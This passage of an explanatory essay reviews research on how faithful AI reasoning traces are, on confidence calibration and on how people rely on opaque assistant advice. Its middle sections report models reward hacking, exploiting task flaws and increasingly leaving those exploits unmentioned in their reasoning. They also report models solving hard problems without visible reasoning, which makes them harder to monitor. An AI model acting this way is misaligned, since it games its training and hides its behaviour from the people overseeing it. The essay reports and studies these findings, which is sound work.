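A hint test can catch a trace that leaves something out. To test whether the model uses what the trace contains, researchers edit the trace and see whether the answer changes. In the venture example, they could change the 60% chance of success to 30% partway through the trace and let the model finish from there. If it still recommends investing, the recommendation probably didn't depend on the calculation.

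*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham and colleagues, 2023) made such changes to the reasoning of early Claude models, cutting it short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing it. According to Young, the main finding was that the reasoning influenced the answer much more on some tasks than on others. The paraphrasing tests gave little sign that the exact wording carried information beyond its ordinary meaning. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) used the same kind of test to compare ways of reasoning. Corrupting the reasoning changed models' answers much more often if they had first broken the question into smaller ones, which suggests that they relied more on what they had written.

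These tests can mislead in both directions. A model may correct the planted mistake, so its answer stays the same even though it was following the reasoning closely. Or it may follow every written step, but something unwritten may have determined which steps it wrote. The trace about diuretics could pass this test, because replacing its claim about potassium might well change the answer, even though the trace doesn't mention the professor.

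### When a problem needs written steps

A good reply to this is that hint tests don't require the model to reason, because it can adopt the suggested answer. When a problem is too hard to solve without written steps, the model has to use some of the steps in its trace to reach an answer.

A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, so a long chain of dependent steps may not fit into the calculation for one token. If the model writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result in the next step. Anthropic's guide gives the example of finding the largest number that divides both 1071 and 462. Dividing 1071 by 462 leaves a remainder of 147, dividing 462 by 147 leaves 21, and 21 divides 147 exactly, so the answer is 21. Each division after the first uses the remainder from the one before. If a model could not do all of this in a single pass, it would have to write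 the remainders somewhere in its text, where a reader could check them.

A trace can therefore be informative without being completely faithful. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separately measures whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything the model needed to reach its answer. It uses difficult tasks that the model solves, where the case for traces being informative is strongest. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* adds practical evidence, reporting that reading a model's trace can reveal misbehavior far more effectively than watching only its actions and outputs.

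The reply is weaker for advice than for mathematics. A model can produce "yes, invest" without any calculation, and a wrong recommendation isn't obvious the way a wrong remainder is. An assistant that works out a retirement plan year by year may need its written steps. But an assistant asked only whether the user should accept a job offer could settle on an answer at once and then write the reasons.

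### Why traces may become less informative

The reply also depends on how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and this ability has grown. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied this in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* Monitorability is the degree to which someone can identify particular aspects of a model's behavior, in this case by reading its trace. The study used two indirect measures: how well a model solves problems without written reasoning, and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains.

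Models reasoned better without writing when their initial training had made them better at predicting text, and some design changes also helped. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results, could increase models' control over the trace, as could training on text written by other models. Wang and colleagues call their measures imperfect but conclude that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their traces. Better text prediction is also a main route to more capable models, so developers can't easily give it up.

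OpenAI had been more optimistic in March. Its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested 13 models on instructions about how to write their reasoning, and no frontier model complied more than 15.4% of the time. One small model's control over its reasoning fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning, whereas the November study found that such training can increase control. The effect may depend on the kind of training, and later models may not score as low as those tested in March.

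GPT-6 Astra shows the change in a released product. OpenAI's safety document, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that on the company's standard tests the model's trace reveals less about misbehavior than earlier models' traces did. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute estimated that Astra did so on problems that would take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models.

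Comparing the two options in the venture example takes a person with a calculator much less than 40 minutes. A model like Astra could probably do it without writing anything down, so a user can no longer assume that the steps it shows were necessary. But the model may not work this way when it gives advice, and the steps it writes may still guide its answer.

Training can also make traces less revealing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) warns that rewarding a model for good-looking answers may also change its reasoning text, since the same parameters often produce both. Rewarding the reasoning text directly carries a similar risk. Google's safety document for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small experimental run of this kind. The model sometimes earned its reward by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing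 it properly. The share of these exploits that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the rate of mentions stayed roughly constant. The result complicates the case for showing raw traces to the public, because a company that displays them has a reason to train them to look presentable.

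### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to the model itself can examine its computation as well as its text. For every token, a language model computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, and interpretability researchers try to work out what they represent. One common tool is a probe, a small statistical model trained to predict some fact from the activations.

A researcher could train a probe on many other questions to predict the model's final answer from its activations, then apply it to the potassium question. If the probe predicted D before the trace had discussed any drug, the argument that followed would look like rationalization. This would not prove that the professor's opinion caused the answer, since a probe shows only that information is present in the model. To test for a cause, the researcher could alter the activations that represent the opinion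 and let the model continue. If the model went back to B, that would be good evidence that the opinion had decided this particular answer, whatever the trace contained.

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) combines both approaches. The researchers corrupt a reasoning step, remove all the later ones, and examine the model's internal states as well as its answer. This helps them distinguish a real break in the reasoning from a superficial change in the output, and find where in the chain a step has the most influence. They use syntax, logic and arithmetic tasks formatted with explicit intermediate steps, whereas advice about a job offer has no agreed sequence of steps to corrupt.

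Ordinary users of a hosted assistant cannot apply these methods because they receive only text and have no access to the activations. An expert with full access would still have to decide in advance what to look for, and ruling out the professor's influence would not rule out that of the question's wording or some pattern in the training data. Developers have also made limited use of such tools. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that OpenAI had no other technique for looking inside Astra to fall back on if its trace became uninformative, though it was investing in alternatives.

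If an assistant displayed a probe's output next to its advice, an 80% score for "relied on someone else's opinion" would be useful only if somebody had measured how often such scores are wrong on questions like the user's own.

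## How assistants express confidence and how people read it

An assistant can also display how confident it is, and the user needs to know how well its stated confidence matches how often its answers are correct. This match is called calibration. If an assistant is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

Confidence in an answer can differ from the probability of an event. An assistant might be 95% confident that 60% of ventures like the friend's succeed. The user would put the 60% into the expected utility calculation and use the 95% to judge how far to rely on it. Confidence and probability are the same only when the answer is itself a forecast, such as "the venture will succeed."

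### Where a confidence figure comes from

Researchers get a confidence figure from the probabilities of the words, by asking the model, or by comparing repeated answers.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) calculates a model's confidence in a whole word by averaging the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities and converting the result back into a probability. A word made of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 gets a confidence of √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. Such figures are easy to compute, but they measure the model's confidence in its wording. If "doctor" and "physician" fit equally well, a model may give each a probability near 50% even when it is certain of the medical fact.

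Asking the model to state its confidence as a number avoids this problem and works even when the company hides the token probabilities. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model asked before it reasons can only estimate its chance of solving the problem, whereas a model asked afterwards can judge the answer it produced. Without special training, models mostly give high numbers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten answers to each of many mathematics problems from three small models. The models gave confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of the answers, and their figures clustered at a few high values whether the answers were right or wrong.

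Researchers can also ask a model the same question many times and count how many answers agree. If eight of ten replies name the same drug, the confidence estimate is 80%. This method doesn't require the model to rate its own confidence, but ten replies take about ten times as much computation as one. Agreement also shows only that the answer is stable, because a model that has learned a false claim may repeat it in every reply.

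These methods can disagree about the same text. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared how decisive a reasoning trace sounded with several measures of the model's internal confidence. More decisive traces tended to have higher confidence when it was measured from token probabilities (a correlation of 0.63), but decisiveness was almost unrelated to confidence measured by repeated sampling (0.10).

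### Measuring calibration

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups by stated confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. They then average the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of all answers:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers. It gives 60 of them at 90% confidence, and 45 of these are right, which is 75%. It gives the other 40 at 60% confidence, and 24 are right, which is exactly 60%. The error is:

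0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09

An assistant can reduce this error to zero and still be uninformative. In the example, 69 of the 100 answers are right. If the assistant gave every answer a confidence of 69%, its ECE would be zero, but the user could not tell which answers to doubt. The original figures were miscalibrated but more useful. A user with time to check 40 answers could choose the ones given at 60% and find 16 mistakes, compared with about 12 among 40 answers picked at random.

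For this reason, researchers usually report two other measures. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for an assistant that always gives the same figure and 1 for an assistant whose right answers all have higher confidence than its wrong ones. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and poor calibration and poor separation of right from wrong answers both raise the score.

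| Confidence the assistant states | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 60% | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.222 |
| always 69% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.214 |
| 75% or 60% | 0 | 0.58 | 0.209 |

The last assistant gives the same answers as the first, but with 75% confidence instead of 90%. It has the best Brier score because it is calibrated and somewhat informative.

An assistant's confidence can be well calibrated overall and still not show which answers are likely to be correct. One of the training methods that Finlay and colleagues compared produced a model with an ECE of 0.023, almost the lowest in the comparison, but an AUROC of 0.508. The model answered 82.8% of the questions correctly, and its Brier score of 0.143 is about what it would have received with a constant confidence of 83%.

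### How well models are calibrated

Assistants usually express confidence through their choice of words, which can differ from their internal confidence. Gani and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on five sets of questions, covering olympiad mathematics, graduate-level science, law, multi-step reasoning and very hard expert questions. Another language model rated how decisive each reasoning step sounded, from 0 to 1. The researchers defined faithfulness as 1 minus the gap between decisiveness and internal confidence, so a score of 1 means the model sounds exactly as sure as it is. Scores generally fell between 0.64 and 0.78.

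The models also sounded too sure on questions they could not answer. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 63% of the olympiad problems and 6% of the expert questions, but its decisiveness fell only from 0.83 to 0.68.

A more hesitant style did not make the models' wording more faithful to their internal confidence. Gani and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained to reason at length, whose traces contained more self-questioning and correction. On the science questions, average decisiveness was lower in the trained version (0.46, compared with 0.80), but one measure of internal confidence was slightly higher (0.89, compared with 0.84). Prompts designed to make the wording more faithful had almost no average effect. These models are much less capable than the leading assistants of late 2026, which may behave differently.

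Training a model to state a number has worked much better. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, had a model answer factual questions and state a confidence p. They rewarded it with 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the model's true chance of being right is q, its average reward is:

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2qp − p²

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, p, equals its actual chance of being right, q. A model with a 60% chance of being right averages 0.36 if it states 60% confidence but 0.27 if it states 90%. The maximum average reward is q², so being right more often also raises the reward.

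After this training, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly from 34.5% to 35.8%. Errors made with more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% of all errors to 3.9%. The model did not simply learn to give its average accuracy as its confidence every time, because that would have produced a Brier score of about 0.230, and the trained model scored 0.166.

Guo and colleagues also trained a model to insert a warning marker in its reasoning when a step seemed unreliable. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and none with it. Under these rewards, adding the marker gives a higher expected score when the chance of being right is below about 57%. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a warning rose from 38% to 59%.

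Finlay and colleagues trained models to state their confidence both before and after reasoning. They rewarded the initial estimate for matching the share of attempts at the problem that succeeded, and the later one for matching whether that particular answer was correct. On mathematics problems like those used in training, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.208 to 0.028 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.137 to 0.022 for a 30-billion-parameter one.

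Good calibration on one subject may not carry over to another. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions of which both models answered only about 5% correctly, training reduced their calibration errors from 0.720 and 0.887 to 0.296 and 0.399, but they were still far too confident. Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness within mathematics, where a trained model's accuracy dropped by 39.1% from an easier test to a harder one but its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

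They argue that a model learns only from the confidence figures it produces during training. If it almost never produces "30%," training can rarely reward it for doing so when 30% is right. They therefore first showed the model examples with confidence figures spread over the whole range. With one standard training method, this reduced ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general questions.

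All of these experiments used questions with checkable answers. "Should I take the job?" has no such answer, so developers cannot train or test an assistant's confidence in its recommendation in the same way. They can, however, test the forecasts behind the recommendation.

### Forecasting real events

Forecasting tournaments test probabilities for events that have not happened yet, so a model cannot have learned the answers in training. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. In its spring 2026 tournament, the teams gave probabilities on 99 questions about topics like gasoline prices and economic policy. Metaculus chose the bot team by its results on other questions and hid the professionals' forecasts so the bots could not copy them.

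For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b / p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. If the bots give an event 50%, the professionals give it 60%, and it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.5 / 0.6), or about −18. The bots' average rose from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 to −1.25 by spring 2026.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots scored an average of −0.26 against the professionals in the following season. They would get the same score by saying 59.84% where the professionals said 60%. The difference is far too small to show that the professionals were better (p = 0.935), although the two groups may have differed widely on individual questions. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

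Other comparisons suggest the same conclusion but are less direct. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the institute has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges the same limitation. The Metaculus comparison does not have this limitation because people and bots answered the same questions in the same season.

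The leading forecasting bots search the news, query several models and combine the results. A person who opens a chat app does not get that kind of forecast, or the forecast of a ten-bot team. In the spring tournament, the best bot using a single model with Metaculus's standard prompt came 18th of 173. But Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialized systems.

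A more lasting problem is that advice requires conditional forecasts of what would happen if the user did one thing or another. Alexander lists these among the abilities researchers still need to test. They are hard to score because a person who chooses one of two jobs never learns how the other would have turned out. The tournaments also use questions of public interest with clear rules for settling them. An assistant that forecasts gasoline prices well may know little about the friend's business, and the user's account of it may be one-sided.

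### What people take from the wording

Even a well-calibrated model can mislead people if its text conveys more confidence than its internal confidence supports. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared models' internal confidence with people's estimates of whether the models' answers were right. People who read the answers with the models' ordinary explanations tended to overestimate their accuracy. Their estimates also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate.

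The researchers then changed the explanations so that the wording matched the model's internal confidence. People's estimates moved closer to the model's confidence, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This improvement depended on the researchers matching the wording to the confidence, which Gani and colleagues' results suggest models do not reliably do themselves.

The way an assistant words its doubt can affect how much people rely on it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine's answers opened with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but," people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. They seemed to improve because they followed fewer of its wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal doubt,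 such as "It's not clear, but," had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. Readers may take the impersonal phrase as a remark about the state of medical knowledge rather than a warning about the answer.

### Showing people where the doubt lies

A single confidence phrase or figure covers the whole answer, but an assistant may be sure of one claim in it and unsure of another. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detailed figures help. They recruited 275 US adults who had a university degree and had used language models but did not work in medicine, and analyzed results from the 192 who passed the screening and attention checks. Each person answered eight hard medical questions with the help of prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model. Half of the prepared answers were wrong.

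The researchers randomly assigned people to four versions of the display, and the final sample had 48 in each group:

- no confidence information
- one bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer
- a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, with an uncertainty figure for each
- red highlighting on individual words, darker where the model was less certain

Everyone could follow links in the answer or search the web before making a yes-or-no decision. In the table, "followed" means a person's final answer matched the assistant's. Confidence in one's own answer is on a scale from 1 to 5.

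| Display | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Accuracy | Confidence in own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No figures | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Word-level highlighting raised overall agreement with the assistant from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about six percentage points for both right and wrong answers. The study used equal numbers of each, so the gain from agreeing with more right answers and the loss from agreeing with more wrong ones canceled out. Some participants said the highlighting guided their attention to what needed checking, but opinions were divided. Readers may have agreed more because they took the unhighlighted words as verified.

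Step-level figures did not change agreement, but they reduced outside checking. People who saw the figures clicked links in about 32% of cases, compared with 56% in the group without them, and searched the web in 25% of cases, compared with 34%. They also said more often that they had relied on the assistant's response. One participant explained that the tool seemed to have already summarized all the key information.

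The drop in web searches was partly sensible. People who saw step-level figures searched in only 16% of cases when the assistant was right but in 34% when it was wrong, which is about the average rate among people who saw no figures. Yet both groups accepted wrong answers equally often, so searching more selectively did not help people reject them.

No display reliably improved accuracy. The whole-answer and step-level figures made people less confident in their own final answers but did not lead them to correct mistakes. Questionnaires about trust in the assistant showed no significant differences between the groups, so a company that measured only stated trust would have missed the extra agreement and reduced checking that the displays caused.

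The poor quality of the confidence figures may explain much of the disappointing result. The figures came from GPT-4o mini. The researchers wanted to reproduce the overconfidence that people meet in practice, so they did not select the figures for quality and removed only obvious conflicts between the displays. Even careful readers will struggle to reject wrong answers when the confidence figures for those answers are high.

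The three displays also differed in more than their level of detail. The word-level figures came from token probabilities, while the other two displays used numbers that the model gave when asked, and each display had its own design. The extra agreement in the word-level group might therefore be due to the red highlighting or the source of the numbers rather than the level of detail. The researchers argue that each level calls for its own method and design in practice, so using one format for all three would have been artificial.

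With 48 people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest improvement in accuracy. None of the participants saw figures from a model trained to state its confidence accurately. Showing people such figures would be a fairer test of whether they can use the information well.

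## Whether opacity lowers people's trust

A test of whether opacity lowers trust has to measure both stated trust and reliance, because the two can differ, as the experiment with confidence displays showed. The cleanest test would give two groups the same advice and show only one group how the assistant produced it. Experiments that add an explanation to the advice come close, though the explanation may not be faithful to that process. Most surveys measure trust in general, and many experiments give everyone the same kind of opaque advice. Those experiments can show that people rely on an opaque assistant, but not how much they would rely on a transparent one.

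### What people say in surveys

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults. Of these, 49% used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. Pew asked the others how much each of five possible reasons for not using one applied. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, and concern about personal information for 54%. The statement "I don't trust them to give accurate information" was a major reason for 45% and a minor one for another 30%.

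Three quarters of non-users had some distrust of chatbots' accuracy, but none of the five reasons in the survey was about how a chatbot arrives at its answers. The survey therefore cannot show whether people doubted the accuracy because the process is hidden or for another reason, such as a news story or a friend getting bad advice.

Many people who use chatbots have doubts about them too. In an October 2025 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, 48% of people who got health information from chatbots called it highly convenient, but only 18% called it highly accurate, and 23% called it not too accurate or not at all accurate. By comparison, 65% of people who got information from health care providers called it highly accurate. Among frequent chatbot users, 45% called the chatbots' information highly accurate, compared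 with 13% of occasional users. Using a chatbot may make people trust it, or people who already trust it may use it more.

A newer survey measured helpfulness instead. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of US adults used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons in June 2026. Of these users, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and 5% unhelpful. People can find information helpful without trusting it. For example, a quick, free answer can help someone decide what to ask a doctor even if they doubt that it is right.

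Distrust is also common outside the United States. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports on a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted from November 2024 to January 2025. More than half were unwilling to trust AI. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that two thirds of people in the study used AI regularly, and about half did not feel they understood AI, or when and how it was in use. This finding about understanding is closer to opacity than Pew's questions are, but it concerns AI as a whole rather than how an assistant reaches a recommendation. The figures also don't show that the people who felt they didn't understand AI were the ones who distrusted it.

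In *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025) tested whether teaching people about AI raises their trust in it, as it might if ignorance lowered trust. They randomly assigned 280 Italians to read a history of AI, a description of its technical characteristics and abilities, or a recipe for tiramisu. Everyone then rated imaginary AI systems for medicine, insurance and personal relationships. Neither text about AI produced significantly more trust than the recipe. Participants who scored higher on a measure of AI awareness trusted the systems slightly less. Trust was highest for insurance and lowest for relationships, although participants could see no more of how the insurance systems worked. However, the texts described AI in general, and explaining how a system had reached a particular recommendation might have had more effect.

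Opacity can protect trust by hiding something that would reduce it. In Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), 46% of people across 32 countries said they would trust a generative AI tool less if advertisers influenced its answers. A person using such a tool could react this way only if they knew or suspected that advertisers were involved.

### Opaque advice and the willingness to say "I don't know"

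In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI advice changes people's decisions about whether they know enough to answer a question. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always leave an answer blank or write "I don't know." The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions so that the language model giving the advice, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong.

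In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, while those who could ask the model declined 6% of the time. The model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers. This time, the rates were 44% without AI and 3% with it.

The other three experiments also tested the effect of money. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. In Study 3, the researchers repeated these terms before every question. In Study 4, they did the same and also showed the advice automatically, as a search engine might.

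| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the three experiments, when no money was at stake, people with AI gave correct answers about a third as often as people without it (9.2% compared with 27.5%). Since they also answered more questions, the advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as prompting answers to questions they would otherwise have skipped. Only Study 2 measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. AI raised it from 29.6 to 75.9 without money at stake and from 37.7 to 73.5 with money at stake.

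People gained as much for a right answer as they lost for a wrong one, so a risk-neutral person should answer only with at least a 50% chance of being right, and a cautious person should require a higher chance. In Study 3, people without AI were right 27% of the time and wrong 32% of the time, and lost an average of about half a cent per question. People with AI were right 16% of the time and wrong 76% of the time, and lost an average of about 6 cents per question.

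Participants could not have known that the researchers had chosen the questions to produce bad advice. Assistants are often right in everyday use, and the leading models that the researchers tried frequently answered most of these film questions correctly, so a person used to such models could reasonably have expected better advice. The experiments show how much harm people can suffer when a normally useful adviser fails without warning. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how people behave when the advice is usually right.

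Some participants seem to have had doubts that they acted on only when mistakes cost money. In Study 3, participants asked for advice on an average of 4.53 of the six questions when money was at stake, down from 5.27 when it was not. Putting money at stake also increased right answers among people with AI, but not among people without it.

None of the five experiments measured trust. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the AI, that having an answer ready may have made committing to one feel easier, or that the fluent wording may have made them stop doubting sooner. If the second explanation is right, a person could rely on an assistant without trusting it much.

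### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. In three experiments, they gave people a mixture of right and wrong advice on puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the total would be $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents.

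Some participants could consult GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, while solving seven puzzles. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short justification. In the first experiment, 238 people had the assistant and 121 did not.

People with the assistant consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with AI solved 71.0% when the assistant was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one. Average confidence was 77% with the assistant and 65% without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

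The 79.8% overstates the assistant's influence, because some people would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, but it includes puzzles on which people never consulted the assistant. If the wrong advice affected only the puzzles on which people did consult it, it reduced accuracy on those puzzles by about 27 percentage points.

People could have checked the answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle by adding two prices, without knowing anything about the model, so opacity didn't stop them from catching these mistakes. People can check some real advice the same way, such as a loan comparison with an arithmetic error, but they can't do this for a forecast of whether a friend's venture will succeed.

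In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for right answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. This raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20.0% to 42.3%, and they followed right advice slightly more often. Because these participants received both payments and feedback, the experiment cannot show which one helped. A person choosing between two jobs would also not get such feedback.

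People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In the first experiment, a trust score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of following them. But participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so using the assistant may have influenced the trust they reported.

People with lower trust also tended to ask for less advice. In the second experiment, 170 of 485 participants consulted the assistant on at most one puzzle, and their average trust score was about a point lower than the others'. Pew's surveys fit this pattern, since many non-users distrust chatbots' accuracy. General distrust may therefore keep people from opening a chat app but protect them less once they have asked a question and received a fluent answer.

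### Unexpected advice

When advice matches what people already think, they can take it as confirmation and have little reason to ask how the assistant produced it. Surprising advice is more likely to make them notice that they can't see the assistant's reasons. They may then try to work out those reasons, or they may accept or reject the advice without much thought.

Three experiments by di Prisco and Dello Russo, in *Sensemaking and AI* (2026), examined how people react to an AI's suggestion when their own understanding of the task has just failed unexpectedly. In the first experiment, such a failure made people more likely to accept the suggestion blindly, but also more likely to work hard at explaining it.

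In the second experiment, the researchers asked people to think aloud. When their own understanding failed, people tended to leave the original task and look for reasons the opaque suggestion might be right, ignoring other available clues. The researchers call this "problematization pivoting." The third experiment added evidence that this pivoting can harm performance when the suggestion is wrong.

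Thinking hard about opaque advice can increase reliance on it. Suppose an investor believes a friend's venture has a signed contract with a major customer, then learns that it doesn't. If an assistant unexpectedly recommends investing anyway, the investor may spend an evening thinking of reasons the assistant could be right instead of studying the venture's accounts, which would be a better use of the time.

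### Seeing an adviser make mistakes

Shaw and Nave recall two well-known psychological findings about algorithms that predate the current assistants and seem to conflict. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described "algorithm aversion," in which people often use an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore described "algorithm appreciation," in which people frequently prefer an algorithm's judgment to a human's in structured tasks. Both findings can hold if people view algorithms favorably at first and less so after seeing errors. Because this kind of aversion is a reaction to a visible mistake, it can occur however much or little the person knows about how the algorithm works.

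Users of current assistants react differently to errors. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations, which are false but plausible statements by a language model. Of the 187 who used LLMs, about two thirds said they had come across hallucinations. Asked about the effect on their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight fall and 31% a large one.

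The researchers conclude that hallucinations lead people to adjust their trust to the situation rather than distrust everything. One participant explained, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%," but trusted it only 70–80% when it had to be right. Only 11% of participants described consciously adjusting their trust in this way. The 49% whose trust did not change may already have allowed for errors or may not have cared.

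These are people's own accounts, which may not match what they do. In one of two larger surveys cited by Ryser and colleagues, fewer than a third of users regularly checked AI-generated content. In the other, 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

People can lose trust over an error only if they notice it. In the survey, 14% were unsure whether they had ever encountered a hallucination, and some seem to have lost trust only after seeing an example in the questionnaire. Without that example, they might have kept trusting the assistant, because its mistakes read as smoothly as its correct answers.

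### Choosing not to see the explanation

Opacity itself may not bother most people, since many participants in an experiment by the economist Alex Chan passed up an explanation of an AI's predictions. *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, summarizes his results. Participants acted as loan officers and divided $10,000 of real money, lent without interest, between two unemployed people. A risk-scoring system had rated one low risk and the other high risk. About 80% of participants chose to see these predictions, but only about 45% chose to see how the AI had reached them.

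Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than others to look at the prediction and more likely to avoid the explanation, especially when they knew the explanation might involve race or gender. In a version that emphasized checking for fairness, they skipped the explanation about 10 percentage points more often than participants with a neutral bonus. When Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, this difference almost disappeared. Participants seem to have been avoiding learning that a profitable decision might be discriminatory.

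People can also fail to see the value of an explanation. In a second experiment, an AI labeled a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Chan asked participants what they would pay to learn whether the employment gap was the reason. He then told them that the borrower had spent those years studying full-time for a professional certificate, which made the gap harmless.

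This should have made the explanation more valuable, but the amount participants would pay fell by 25.6%. If the AI had penalized the gap, they would now know to discount its label, and if it had found another problem, they would know to take the label more seriously. The amount rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan guided them through this reasoning.

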